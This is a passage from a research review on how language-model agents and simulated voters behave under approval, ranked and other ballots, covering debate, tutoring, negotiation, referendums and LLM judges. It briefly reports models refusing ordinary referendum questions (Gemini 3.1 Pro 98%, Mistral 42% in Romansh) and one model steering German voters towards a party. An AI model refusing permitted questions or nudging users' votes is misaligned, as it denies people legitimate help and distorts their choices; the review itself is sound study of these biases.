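Kaesberg reports objection rates for the groups' real answers of around 20% on most datasets and around 70% on StrategyQA. The groups got more than half of the StrategyQA questions right under nearly every protocol, so the agents must have rejected many correct answers. This is the opposite of agreeableness, yet StrategyQA is also the dataset where the 8B model's approval votes stalled most. On MMLU-Pro, agents objected so seldom that they must have let most of the wrong answers pass. Together, these results don't look like the effect of a fixed readiness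 to say yes. The wording of the question probably matters too, since "critically evaluate" invites objections in a way that "approve any number" does not.

The effect of the stalled votes on scores also varied. A tie between copies of the same answer is harmless, because choosing any of them gives the same result. On StrategyQA, two-thirds of the 8B model's approval votes reached the limit, yet approval scored as well as single choice. But with the 70B model, approval scored only 50.2 on MMLU, against 75.5 for single choice, and 46.4 on StrategyQA, which is below chance.

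Bad approval ballots can't explain that drop. On MMLU, 89% of the 70B model's approval votes ran to the limit. Those debates scored at most 56%, even assuming that every vote that ended sooner picked a wrong answer. The same model scored 72.7% without debate. The default answer used at the limit was therefore much worse than a single agent's usual answer, which points to a fault in how the system chose or formatted it. Kaesberg describes the default as the first agent's answer in one place and the last agent's in another.

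Full rankings produce a decision in these cases, but the decision may not reflect a preference. In the sample ranked vote, all three agents had answered "Southampton Philharmonic Choir and Southampton Choral Society" and then ranked the three identical answers in the order they were listed. A Borda count of those ballots gives the same wide but meaningless margin as the copied rankings on the payment page. Approve-all ballots would have tied, showing that the agents saw no difference between the answers.

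A simpler fix than changing the ballot would be to merge identical answers before the vote, or to pick at random among the answers with the most approvals. Either would have settled the ties between duplicates without asking the agents for anything more, but neither would help with an agent that approves right and wrong answers alike.

Another approach is to make the answers differ more. Kaesberg and colleagues noticed that agents often just polished the first agent's answer, so they made each agent draft its own before any discussion. On StrategyQA, similarity between answers fell slightly, to 0.870, and average accuracy across the protocols rose from 58.3% to 62.8%. A stricter version, in which agents saw each other's solutions only between turns, lowered similarity to 0.845 and raised accuracy to 65.7%. Single choice and ranking gained most from the separate drafts, and approval hardly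 gained. If duplicate answers cause the ties, approval votes should stall less often in these versions, but the paper doesn't report how often they stalled.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly testing rankings against approval, since only the protocol changed between conditions. But each protocol had its own debates, with new personas and new answers. The sample approval vote on the choir question included a music critic, an event coordinator and an "information architect", none of whom took part in the ranked vote. No agent marked the same list on both ballots, so we can't tell from the study whether an agent that over-approves also ranks badly. The models are also small and old by current standards, so the 59% rate for Llama 3 8B is weak evidence of how a current model would behave.

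### Tutors that disagree by design

Approval votes stalled much less often in Qiu and Gill's tutoring system, where four agents propose different replies to a student. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model than either version of Llama 3. Because the agents have different teaching roles, two proposals are unlikely to be the same, although Qiu and Gill warn that the agents sometimes converge.

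The voting procedure also limits position effects. The program hides the authors' names and gives the proposals new random labels for each voter. If the vote ties, the agents criticise the tied proposals and vote again on only those. If that vote also ties, the result is decided by a fixed ranking of roles, with the agent that breaks the task into steps at the top and the reflection agent, which prompts the student to reflect, at the bottom.

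| Ballot | Votes left to the fixed order | Turns won by the reflection agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cumulative | 3% | 48% |
| Full ranking | 5% | 19% |
| Single choice | 10% | 40% |
| Approval | 14% | 30% |

Approval again comes last, but by a much smaller margin. With about 230 votes per ballot type, the difference between approval and single choice (roughly 33 unresolved ties against 22) could easily be chance. The difference between approval and ranking (33 against 11) is harder to attribute to chance, although votes from the same tutoring session are not independent.

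Qiu and Gill used a newer model, but they also used proposals that differ by design, four voters instead of three, and a second vote on a shorter list. Any of these could change the number of ties, so the tie rate alone doesn't show that the newer model has better judgement. They also don't report how many proposals the agents approved. A 14% tie rate could result if agents approve two good proposals out of four, or if they approve nearly everything and happen to leave out different ones.

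The last column of the table shows that a decisive ballot isn't necessarily a neutral one. Cumulative voting and ranking both settle nearly every vote, yet the reflection agent wins almost half the time under cumulative voting and less than a fifth of the time under ranking. The fixed order decides too few of these votes to explain the difference. Perhaps some agents strongly favour the reflection agent's replies while others place them low. In cumulative voting, a voter can put most of its 25 points on one such reply, whereas Borda scoring gives at most 3 points for a first place and none for a last place. Without a standard for the best reply, we can't tell which ballot led to better choices.

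The results from simulated students are only weak evidence for choosing between the voting methods. Students did better under approval on science questions but better under ranking on programming problems. After tutoring, 84% of students in the ranking condition wrote code that passed all the tests, compared with 72% under approval and 83% with a single general-purpose tutor and no voting. Each condition had only about 38 interactions, so chance could easily produce a 12-point gap, and Qiu and Gill call these outcomes descriptive, not confirmatory.

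### When every agent wants its own proposal

Agents with conflicting goals get stuck for the opposite reason. Cho, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *RoundTable*, gave three GPT-4o mini agents 100 units each of three goods to share out. Every agent prefers a different good. For agent 1, the value of a share is

u₁ = a₁^0.8 × a₂^0.1 × a₃^0.1

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the amounts it receives. An equal split is worth about 33 to each agent, while a split that gives everyone 80 units of their favourite good and 10 of each of the others is worth about 53. The agents could all do better than an equal split, but none of them knows at the start what the others want. In each of ten rounds they send messages, propose an allocation and vote.

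Cho and colleagues tested six voting rules. Three used single-choice ballots and required a plurality, a majority or unanimity. In the other three, agents ranked the proposals (scored 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on), rated each from 1 to 5, or distributed points. None of the six rules was based on approval. The table shows the group's total value as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over 100 runs, with standard errors.

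| Ballot | Average over the first three rounds | After ten rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single choice (plurality) | 64.2 ± 1.9 | 77.0 ± 1.2 |
| Cumulative | 68.6 ± 1.6 | 78.5 ± 1.2 |
| Rating | 74.0 ± 0.9 | 79.9 ± 0.8 |
| Full ranking | 77.3 ± 1.0 | 78.4 ± 1.5 |

Rankings had a clear early lead, but it had almost disappeared by the tenth round. They probably led early because second choices can break ties like the one the single-choice ballot produced on the payment page. If each agent votes only for its own proposal, no proposal wins, and the group keeps whatever it had before, which in the first round is nothing. The group did much worse under a unanimity rule, reaching only 48.5% of the maximum after ten rounds.

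Groups using ratings did about as well as groups using rankings, even though an agent can give every proposal a 5, just as it can approve every proposal. This counts somewhat against the idea that agents must be stopped from endorsing everything. The extra levels on the scale may explain the result, as they did with the parents' ratings. But here the agents also had selfish reasons to mark down each other's proposals, so the experiment is a weak test of agreeableness.

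Rankings lost their advantage in a cooperative task in which three agents, each with a different part of the data, had to predict how a person would rate a film. After ten rounds, the average error was 0.84 rating points with both rankings and plurality, 0.79 with ratings, and 0.76 with cumulative voting.

Cho and colleagues also told the agents that identical proposals would count as one. Kaesberg and colleagues' ballots seem to lack this merging step, which would be easy to add to an approval vote.

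### Counting the same rankings in different ways

Even if rankings don't reduce agreeableness, they might help a group find the right answer, since they record more than each voter's favourite. Zhao and colleagues tested this with eight older models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4. Ten copies of the same model each ranked the answers to a multiple-choice question without discussion, so none could conform to the others. A program then counted the rankings.

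They compared ten decision methods. Three leave the decision to a single agent, which either votes blindly, reads the others' ballots first or reads made-up random ballots. In range voting, the agents also score each answer, and the highest total wins. The remaining six methods use only the rankings. They include plurality, Borda and instant runoff, along with three less familiar rules:

- Bucklin counts first choices, then adds second choices, then third, until an answer has a majority.
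- Minimax picks the answer whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest.
- Ranked pairs accepts head-to-head results from the most lopsided to the closest, and skips any that would contradict the results it has already accepted.

The next table shows how many percentage points plurality and Borda gained over using a randomly chosen agent's ballot. ARC-Challenge is a set of science questions.

| Model | MMLU: plurality | MMLU: Borda | MMLU-Pro: plurality | MMLU-Pro: Borda | ARC: plurality | ARC: Borda |
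| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| GLM-4 9B | 2.9 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 110B | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

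Voting helped some models a lot and others hardly at all. A group of copies can outperform a single copy only if the copies make different mistakes, and the larger Qwen and Llama models may have returned much the same ranking each time.

The lower places in the rankings added almost nothing. Borda beat plurality in 6 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, tied in 2 and lost in 16. Averaged over all 24, Borda, instant runoff and ranked pairs each came within a tenth of a point of plurality. Borda's few sizeable gains were on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question instead of four, but even there GLM-4 did better with plurality. Plurality also held up well when Zhao and colleagues replaced some voters with ones that answered at random. Most rules kept their accuracy until four of the ten voters were random.

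Lower ranks are more useful for narrowing the options than for making the final choice. Borda and ranked pairs were better than plurality at keeping the right answer among the group's top two or three. This matters if the group has to rule out bad options and leave the final choice to someone else.

All six of these rules count the same full rankings, so even the plurality votes come from agents that had to rank every option. An agent might name a different favourite if asked for only one. The study therefore doesn't compare rankings with real single-choice ballots or approval ballots.

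Range voting is the exception because it requires numerical scores and, like an approval ballot, lets a voter rate every answer highly. With range voting, Llama 3 8B got only 44.4% of ARC-Challenge questions right, compared with 71.3% with plurality. Agreeable scoring might be the cause, but so might a small model's difficulty with numbers and formats, and the accuracy figures aren't enough to tell which. Not all models had this problem. Llama 3 70B did better with range voting than with plurality on all three benchmarks, and GPT-4's accuracy was between 0 and 1.8 points lower with range voting.

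## Simulated referendums, elections and public budgets

When language models stand in for citizens, some approve fewer options than people do, some reject almost every proposal, and some accept almost every one. The language of the ballot can also matter. Llama 4 Maverick voted yes on 65% of Swiss referendum proposals in German and 94% in Italian. Models therefore show no general tendency to approve everything, and the failed approval votes among debating agents are a poor guide to how models vote on public questions.

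### Shorter lists than people's

The Zurich budget experiment of Yang and colleagues provides the closest comparison between language-model voters and people. In an online study, 180 university students had voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on 24 city projects, each costing 5,000 or 10,000 francs. The researchers gave the same project list and voting instructions to 180 voters run on GPT-4 and 180 run on Llama 2. Both models date from 2023, so the results are mostly of historical interest, but they include the number of projects each voter approved, which matters most here.

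On the unlimited approval ballot, the students selected from 2 projects to all 24. Llama 2's ballots clustered around 7 projects, and the median GPT-4 ballot had 5. The models varied much less than the students, and they showed no general lean towards approval on this ballot.

The budget may explain the short lists. The 24 projects would cost 180,000 francs together, and the budget of 60,000 francs pays for between 6 and 12 of them. A voter who picked a set the city could afford would submit a list about as long as the models' lists. The debating agents had no budget, and the three answers on their ballots were often nearly identical.

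Changing the ballot format affected the models' votes more than people's. Yang and colleagues combined each set of ballots into a group ranking of the projects and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. If there are no ties, two rankings put a share (1 + τ)/2 of all project pairs in the same order. Averaged over four ballots (unlimited approval, exactly five approvals, 10 points to distribute, and a ranking of the best five), τ was 0.81 for people, 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for Llama 2.

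The ranked ballot agreed best with the other formats when people voted but worst when Llama 2 did, and GPT-4 was most consistent when distributing points. Yang and colleagues suggest that points may suit model voters better than ranks. The results are only weak evidence against full rankings, because voters ranked just five projects. Llama 2 was also unreliable with points, often assigning more than the 10 allowed.

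The order of the list also mattered, though neither model simply favoured the projects at the top. When the researchers reversed the list, Llama 2's new group ranking was weakly negatively correlated with its old one (τ = −0.2). GPT-4 was less affected by the reversed list, but reversing only the projects' ID numbers raised some of its lowest-ranked projects. A designer who shuffles the options should therefore shuffle their labels too, as Qiu and Gill did for their tutoring agents.

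GPT-4's strong lean was towards particular projects. Without a persona, its voters gave free bike-repair workshops more than five times as many votes as people did, and gave practically none to five other projects, including a children's festival. This changed which projects came out on top. The τ between GPT-4's group ranking and the students' was only 0.39, and Llama 2's ranking was unrelated to theirs (τ = −0.04). Personas built from the students' survey answers raised these figures to 0.54 and 0.12. In the lean model, a lean towards a particular project is the bonus b_ij for a single option, which remains in a ranking.

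Bias also appears in single-choice formats. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a language model recommended one party to each German voter in a sample, and recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of them. A formula that matched voters to parties by their positions picked the AfD for 20%, and 15% reported having voted for it.

### A limit of five, with and without ranks

A simulated transit referendum comes closer to isolating the effect of the ballot, because its designers kept most of the prompt fixed and changed the voting instruction. In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025), 77 agents, one for each community area of Chicago, voted on 27 policies. Each policy combined one of three transit fares ($0.75, $1.25 or $1.75), one of three sales taxes (0.5%, 1% or 1.5%) and one of three fees per car trip (nothing, $0.50 or $1). Each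 agent saw the estimated travel times and costs, reasoned about its community's income and access to transport, and voted without seeing the other ballots.

Depending on the ballot, the agents approved five policies, approved any number, or ranked five. The ranked ballot is also partial, because it orders only 120 of the 351 pairs of policies (10 pairs among the five ranked policies, plus 5 × 22 pairs of a ranked and an unranked policy). So the study can't show what a full ranking would do.

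With GPT-4o agents, Policy 10 won on every ballot. It keeps the current 1% tax, lowers the fare to $0.75 and charges drivers $0.50. What did change was how widely the votes spread, which Yan and colleagues measured by entropy:

E = −Σ P_k log₂ P_k

Here P_k is policy k's share of all the votes in a round. Raising 2 to the power E gives the number of policies that would produce the same entropy if they split the votes evenly.

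| Ballot | Winner | Entropy | Equivalent number of policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank five | Policy 10 | 2.74 | 6.7 |
| Approve five | Policy 10 | 2.93 | 7.6 |
| Approve any number | Policy 10 | 3.57 | 11.8 |

Dropping the ranks made much less difference than dropping the limit, which had a large effect. Without a limit, agents also approved several policies that got no votes on either of the other ballots and that a conventional transport model rated as neither efficient nor fair. This looks like mild over-approval, which a limit of five was enough to prevent. It didn't affect the winner in this one round.

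Yan and colleagues don't give the average number of approvals per agent. In the one unlimited ballot they print, the agent for the Loop (the central business district) approved four policies, fewer than the five that the limited ballot asked for. The entropy is also too low for many agents to have approved every policy. If 8 of the 77 agents had approved all 27 policies, it would have been about 3.9 even if the other 69 had all approved the same four. But the agents could still have approved long lists, since the entropy would be 3.58 if all 77 approved the same dozen policies.

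Changing the model affected the results more than changing the ballot did. Yan and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ranked ballot only, over ten rounds. Policy 10 won all ten rounds with GPT-4o but four with Claude. Policy 1, which differs only in cutting the tax to 0.5%, won the other six. Claude's votes were far more scattered, with an entropy of 4.02, equivalent to an even spread over about 16 policies.

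The two models also differed in tone. A program that scores sentiment rated the GPT-4o agents' reasons as positive in every community, while nearly a third of the Claude agents gave neutral or negative ones. Yan and colleagues link GPT-4o's tone to training for agreeable answers. They may be right about the tone, but this comparison can't measure over-approval, because every agent had to name exactly five policies.

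Nobody in Chicago voted on these policies, so the study has no human baseline. Its benchmark is the transport model, in which Policy 19 has the highest total benefit and Policy 20 is best for the worst-off traveller. Like Policy 10, both have the lowest fare, but their tax is 1.5%. Policy 10, the agents' choice, comes close to the highest total benefit, so it was sensible by this standard. It is unknown whether real residents would have approved more or fewer policies than the agents did.

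### Wrong ballots and similar winners

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2026), in *Generative AI voting*, asked six models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3 8B, to vote as particular people whose real ballots were available for comparison. They varied seven things: the election, the personal details in the prompt, the ballot format, the model, the counting rule, the kind of person who abstains, and how many abstainers a model replaces. Their 363 simulated elections cover only some of the possible combinations. The ballot formats were single choice, approval, scores from 1 to 5 and points to distribute, none of them rankings.

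| Election | Options | People | Match between model and person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US elections, 2012–2020 | 2 | 17,010 | 84.5% |
| Budget survey in Aarau, Switzerland | 5 | 3,314 | 28.0% |
| Actual budget vote in Aarau | 33 | 505 | 5.7% |

Majumdar and colleagues compute the match by taking every pair of options in which the person put one above the other and counting how often the model's ballot does the same. An approve-all ballot scores zero because it puts no option above another. A low score could therefore come from approving too many projects, too few, or the wrong ones, and the averages don't separate these causes.

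The fall from 84.5% to 5.7% also exaggerates the effect of a longer list. A random pick on a single-choice ballot is right half the time with two options and 3% of the time with 33, so some decline is expected from chance alone. The prompts also differed. Those for the American data could include the person's ideology and party, which are nearly enough to predict the vote, while nothing in the Aarau prompts was as informative about a choice among 33 local projects.

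The researchers also checked whether each voter's ballots in different formats agreed with each other. People's ballots agreed 97.1% of the time, and the models' ballots agreed between 71% and 76% of the time. Part of this gap comes from how the human ballots were produced. In the actual Aarau vote, people only distributed points, and the researchers derived the other two ballots from those points. The project with the most points became the single choice, and every project with any points counted as approved. Ballots derived this way can hardly contradict each other. In the earlier survey, however, people filled in each format in turn.

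In that survey, the models' single choices agreed with their scores much better than either agreed with their approvals. An approval cut-off that shifts while the ranking stays the same would produce this pattern, and so would agreeableness. But the pattern could also come from how Majumdar and colleagues convert score ballots to compare them with approval ballots. They treat every project with a score as approved, so a voter that gives a project 1 out of 5 counts as a supporter.

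Although the simulated ballots were mostly wrong, the predicted winners were often right. Mistakes can cancel when the votes are added up. If a model gives Anna's vote to Ben's favourite and Ben's vote to Anna's, both ballots are wrong but the totals are the same. Mistakes don't cancel when all the simulated voters share them, as with GPT-4's lean towards bike projects in Zurich.

The counting rule also affected how closely the models' winners matched the people's. The usual rule for public budgets, "utilitarian greedy", funds the most popular projects in order until the money runs out. The method of equal shares instead gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend only on projects they support, and a project wins if its supporters can pay for it together. Under equal shares and a related proportional rule, average consistency between the models' winners and the people's was 69.9%,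 31.6% higher than under the greedy rule.

Majumdar and colleagues attribute this to cheap projects, which need few supporters to win under equal shares and so keep winning even when many ballots change. In Aarau, 84% of the winners stayed the same when 80% of the voters abstained. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the models stand in well for voters, since a rule whose winners barely change when voters are missing will also produce similar winners when their substitutes are poor. Equal shares also picks more winners, which makes two sets of winners look more alike. When the researchers compared equal numbers of winners, the lead of equal shares over the greedy rule shrank to 22.8%.

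Equal shares is resilient to some kinds of error, but it handles over-approval badly. Suppose three voters share a budget of 90, so each controls 30, and four projects cost 30 each. Voters 1 and 2 both want P, Q and R, and voter 3 wants only S.

| Voter 3's ballot | Winners under the greedy rule | Winners under equal shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S | P, Q, R | P, Q, S |
| P, Q, R, S | P, Q, R | P, Q, R |

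With an honest ballot, voter 3 alone pays for S, and the other two voters can afford two of their three projects. If a model votes on voter 3's behalf and approves everything, the voter's 30 goes towards P, Q and R, which have more supporters, and nothing is left for S. Under the greedy rule, approving everything has the same effect as abstaining, but under equal shares it spends the voter's money on other people's projects. A city that used equal shares to protect minorities would therefore have more reason to worry about agreeable stand-ins, particularly for people with unusual tastes.

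### One proposal at a time

A referendum on a single proposal has no rival options, so a lean towards yes or no directly affects the result. Barmettler compared the models' votes on 48 Swiss proposals with the real outcomes. Eight models gave usable answers in the main test, which used short German summaries, while Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the questions. The table shows how often each model voted yes when given the same kind of summary in each of Switzerland's four national languages.

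| Model | German | French | Italian | Romansh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |

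In German, only Grok and Mistral differed significantly from an even split between yes and no. An even split also roughly matches the electorate's decisions. GPT-5.4 voted yes on 23 of the 48 proposals and matched the real result on 47, so Swiss voters must have accepted 22 or 24. Grok matched 29 results, only slightly more than a voter who always says no would match.

Barmettler reads the two low rates as aversion to change. A yes was the progressive answer in 23 of the 48 votes and the conservative answer in 17. A left-wing voter should accept most of the first group and a right-wing voter most of the second. Grok rejected 21 of the progressive proposals and 16 of the conservative ones, while Mistral rejected 18 and 15. Neither pattern fits an ideology, and Barmettler compares such models to cautious civil servants.

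The evidence against ideology is good, but the votes could reflect either an aversion to change or a mere preference for the word "no". Both would produce the same votes, because on these ballots yes nearly always means change and no means keeping things as they are. Mistral's results in other languages make a settled dislike of change less plausible, since its yes rate rose from 17% in German to 82% in Romansh. The Romansh figure is uncertain because Mistral refused 42% of the questions, but counting those refusals as no would still leave a yes rate of about 48%. Grok's yes rate also rose, from 6% with the short summary to 25% with the full booklet, which includes the arguments on both sides.

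The models may also have memorized some of the results, as their training data probably included news about these votes. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on votes held after a model's release, but had only eight such votes each for Command A and Llama. Memorization might explain GPT-5.4's near-perfect record, but it can't explain Grok's, since a model that had memorized the results would have voted yes about half the time.

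Simulated members of the European Parliament err in the other direction. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, had two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models vote as 710 real politicians on 47 proposals from 2024. The politicians had voted in favour 77% of the time and against 17%, and had otherwise abstained. Even the most accurate model predicted too many votes in favour and almost no abstentions. The smallest Qwen model voted in favour 95% of the time when it answered immediately from the politician's biography, and 84% when it reasoned first.

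Without personas, the larger Llama and Qwen models each supported 43 of the 47 proposals, and the smaller Llama supported 46. Agreeableness could explain this, but Kreutner and colleagues interpret it as a centre-left bias because the votes match the positions of the social democrats and liberals most closely. The prompts may also have contributed, since they presented each proposal through speeches by the political groups, and about two-thirds of the speeches were in favour.

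To test this, the researchers had a model rewrite every speech to argue the opposite side. The larger Llama's support then fell from 43 proposals to 32 and the smaller one's from 46 to 38, while the Qwen models' votes didn't change. So the speeches explain only part of the Llama models' high approval, since both still supported most of the proposals after hearing mainly arguments against them. The Qwen result is consistent with either a bias that ignores merit or firm political views.

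### Telling the ballot from everything else

The differences between these studies can't be credited to the ballot alone, because the models, their roles, the topics and the information in the prompts also differ. Any of these could move the approval rate by more than the ballot does, as the speeches in the European experiment and the languages in the Swiss one did. Zurich's voters picked from a list, while the Swiss and European voters judged one proposal at a time. People say yes more often when they answer one by one, but that alone may not explain why the simulated politicians approved so much more than the Zurich voters, since most of the models in the Swiss referendums also answered one by one and accepted only about half the proposals.

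Comparisons within a study are safer. In Chicago, with GPT-4o, removing the limit on approvals spread the votes without changing the winner. In Zurich, the ballot format affected the models' group rankings more than people's. But neither study included a full ranking, so both compare only partial ballots.

Both papers also print a few complete ballots, which give a glimpse of the same voter using two formats.

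| Voter | Unlimited approval | Best five, in order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 voter in Zurich | 5, 11, 17, 23 | 10, 22, 18, 24, 7 |
| GPT-4o agent for the Loop, Chicago | 10, 11, 19, 20 | 11, 14, 13, 10, 19 |

A voter with a single order of preference and a cut-off should approve the options at the top of its ranking, however agreeable it is, but neither of these voters does. The Zurich voter approves four cycling projects, then ranks five others as its favourites. The Loop agent ranks Policies 14 and 13, which it did not approve, second and third, above two policies that it did approve. Two examples can't show how common this is, and the Zurich voter's answers involved some deliberate randomness, although Chicago's agents ran at the setting meant to minimise it. If such reversals are common, the lean model is too simple for these voters, because changing the ballot changes their order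 of preference as well as their cut-off.

None of these studies can show that a particular approval was excessive, because nobody knows the model voter's true preferences. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues avoid this problem by assigning each model voter a true ranking before it votes. The voter then submits either a complete ranking or a set of approvals, depending on the voting rule. But their benchmark tests whether models vote strategically, and a strategic voter may have good reason to approve an option that an honest voter would leave out.

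## Yes/no and pairwise tests of single models

Tests of single models can show that an endorsement was undeserved, because the tester either knows the right answer or asks the same question in two opposite ways. The tests find leanings both toward and away from approval. Models that check other models' work accept far too much of it, but some models answer "no" to both versions of a moral question, and models that mark essays give slightly lower scores than people do. When a model simply chooses between two options, it has no claim to agree with, and the usual error is that the order of the options affects its choice.

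### Judges that miss bad feedback

The clearest case of over-acceptance comes from Jain and colleagues' study of programming feedback. Six models wrote about 6,000 comments on 366 faulty student programs, and human experts found 453 of the comments invalid. The 14 judges then saw each program, a corrected version, the test results and the comments. The prompt presented the comments as a teaching assistant's, which may invite deference, but it also included a warning that some might be invalid.

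The judges usually accepted over 96% of the valid comments and rejected under 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments, the most of any judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, the fewest.

Gemini may simply have set a higher bar. Suppose a judge gives each comment a score with some random error, distributed as a bell curve, and accepts the comment if the score passes a bar. The acceptance rates then reveal how far apart the judge places valid and invalid comments on average:

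d = z(share of valid accepted) − z(share of invalid accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones has d = 1.75 − 0.67 = 1.08. Gemini has d = 0.99 + 0.09 = 1.08. Under this model, the two judges are equally good at telling valid comments from invalid ones and differ only in how readily they accept comments.

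This favours comparisons over yes/no verdicts. If either judge had to choose the better of a valid and an invalid comment, the agreeableness bias would cancel out and the judge would choose the valid one about 78% of the time. This estimate comes from an assumed model, since Jain and colleagues never asked their judges to compare comments.

Judges do much better with an answer key. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had models mark trivia answers as correct or incorrect against reference answers. They assumed that a judge gives the right verdict with probability P_c and otherwise guesses, saying "correct" with probability P₊. P₊ ranged from 0.19 for JudgeLM 7B to 0.99 for Llama 2 70B and was well above 0.5 for most judges, so most guesses favored accepting the answer. The better judges seldom guessed, though. Llama 3 70B had a P₊ of 0.90 but a P_c of 0.87, which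 implies that it rejected about 88% of wrong answers. Feedback on a program has no single right form to check against, which probably explains much of the gap between this 88% and the 25% in Jain and colleagues' study.

A lenient judge can also rank models correctly. Mistral 7B had a P₊ of 0.87, yet it ranked the nine models that had answered the trivia questions almost exactly as people did (a rank correlation of 0.98). That ranking came from adding up its verdicts on 400 questions per model. The result shows that fairly steady leniency cancels out when models are compared. A judge that had to write out the ranking itself might do worse.

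### Majorities, vetoes and corrections

Adding more judges doesn't remove a bias they all share. Suppose each of 14 judges catches 25% of invalid comments, independently of the others. Under majority voting, a comment counts as valid if at least 8 judges accept it, so 7 rejections are needed to exclude it. The majority would therefore catch only 4% of invalid comments, far fewer than any one judge.

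Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least 4 of the 14 judges call it invalid. If the judges erred independently, this rule would catch 48% of invalid comments. It would reject almost no valid ones, because each judge wrongly rejects 4% of valid comments and four judges would seldom make that mistake on the same comment.

| Rule | Invalid comments caught if judges were independent | Invalid comments caught in the study |
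| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 4% | 19.2% |
| Minority veto | 48% | 30.9% |

The real judges made similar mistakes. Some invalid comments were bad enough for many judges to notice, which helped the majority vote. But all 14 judges accepted more than a quarter of the invalid comments, and no veto can catch those. The veto accepted 95.5% of the valid comments.

The researchers used the verdicts to estimate each feedback-writing model's precision, the share of its comments that are valid. The worst estimate from a single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points. The majority's worst error was 14.8 points at first, because almost 10% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable, and 4.8 points after the researchers repaired most of them. The veto's worst error was 2.8 points, and missing verdicts hardly affected it. However, the researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold,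 so a different task may need a different one.

In a vote between rival options, a veto would mean counting rejections. That can help if agreeable voters still sometimes reject the worst options, but it does nothing about ballots that approve everything.

The other method is a regression that estimates how lenient each judge is and corrects for it. If model i writes valid comments with probability g_i, judge j should accept this share of them:

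P_ij = g_i v_j⁺ + (1 − g_i)(1 − v_j⁻)

Here v_j⁺ is the share of valid comments that judge j accepts, and v_j⁻ is the share of invalid ones that it rejects. Suppose 92.5% of a model's comments are valid, and the judge accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones. The judge will then accept 0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.75 = 94.4% of all the comments. Someone who knows the judge's rates can work backwards from 94.4% to 92.5%, but this estimate is sensitive to the rejection rate. Using 20% instead of 25%, the same 94.4% would give an estimate of 90.2%.

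With 14 writers and 14 judges, there are 196 acceptance rates and 42 unknowns. The regression chooses the values that best fit the acceptance rates while staying close to the human labels where these exist. Without human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. As with approval ballots, acceptance rates alone can't distinguish leniency from good work. Labels for one model's comments made the regression as accurate as the veto, and labels for five models reduced the largest error to 1.2 points.

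The comparison with the veto slightly favours the regression. Calibrating on five of the six labelled models leaves only one for testing. The regression's 1.2 points is an average over the six possible choices of test model, whereas the veto's 2.8 points is its worst error on any of the six. The regression also corrects only the overall share and doesn't identify which comments are invalid, which a group voting on particular options needs to know.

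Jain and colleagues used yes/no verdicts because, they argue, a relative ranking can hide whether anything in it is correct. This is the missing zero point again, and it is a direct argument against full rankings. Their evidence is that models with high Elo ratings, which come from people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, could still be poor at rejecting invalid feedback. This shows that general popularity is a bad guide to a specific skill, but not that a ranking of the comments themselves would mislead.

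The objection matters more when the group may have to reject every option than when one option has to win. Rankings would also have prevented Jain and colleagues from measuring the bias, which they could do only because their judges were free to accept everything.

### Statements and their opposites

A tester without an answer key can pair each statement with its opposite. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now long out of date. The models rated 50 statements about themselves from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Some statements described a trait, such as extraversion, and others described its opposite.

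To put both on one scale, the researchers flipped the scores for the opposite statements, so that a score s became 6 − s. They then defined agree bias as

a = (average score on trait statements) − (average flipped score on opposite statements)

Someone who answers consistently has about the same average on both, so a is near zero. A program that always answers 5 has a = 5 − 1 = 4. In the lean model, a general lean of b raises the first average by b and lowers the second by b, so a = 2b.

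People's average agree bias was close to zero in a sample of about a million online responses. GPT-4's was 0.6, which was higher than that of 89% of people, but this wasn't statistically significant. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 both had an agree bias of 1.5, which means they rated every statement about three-quarters of a point too high.

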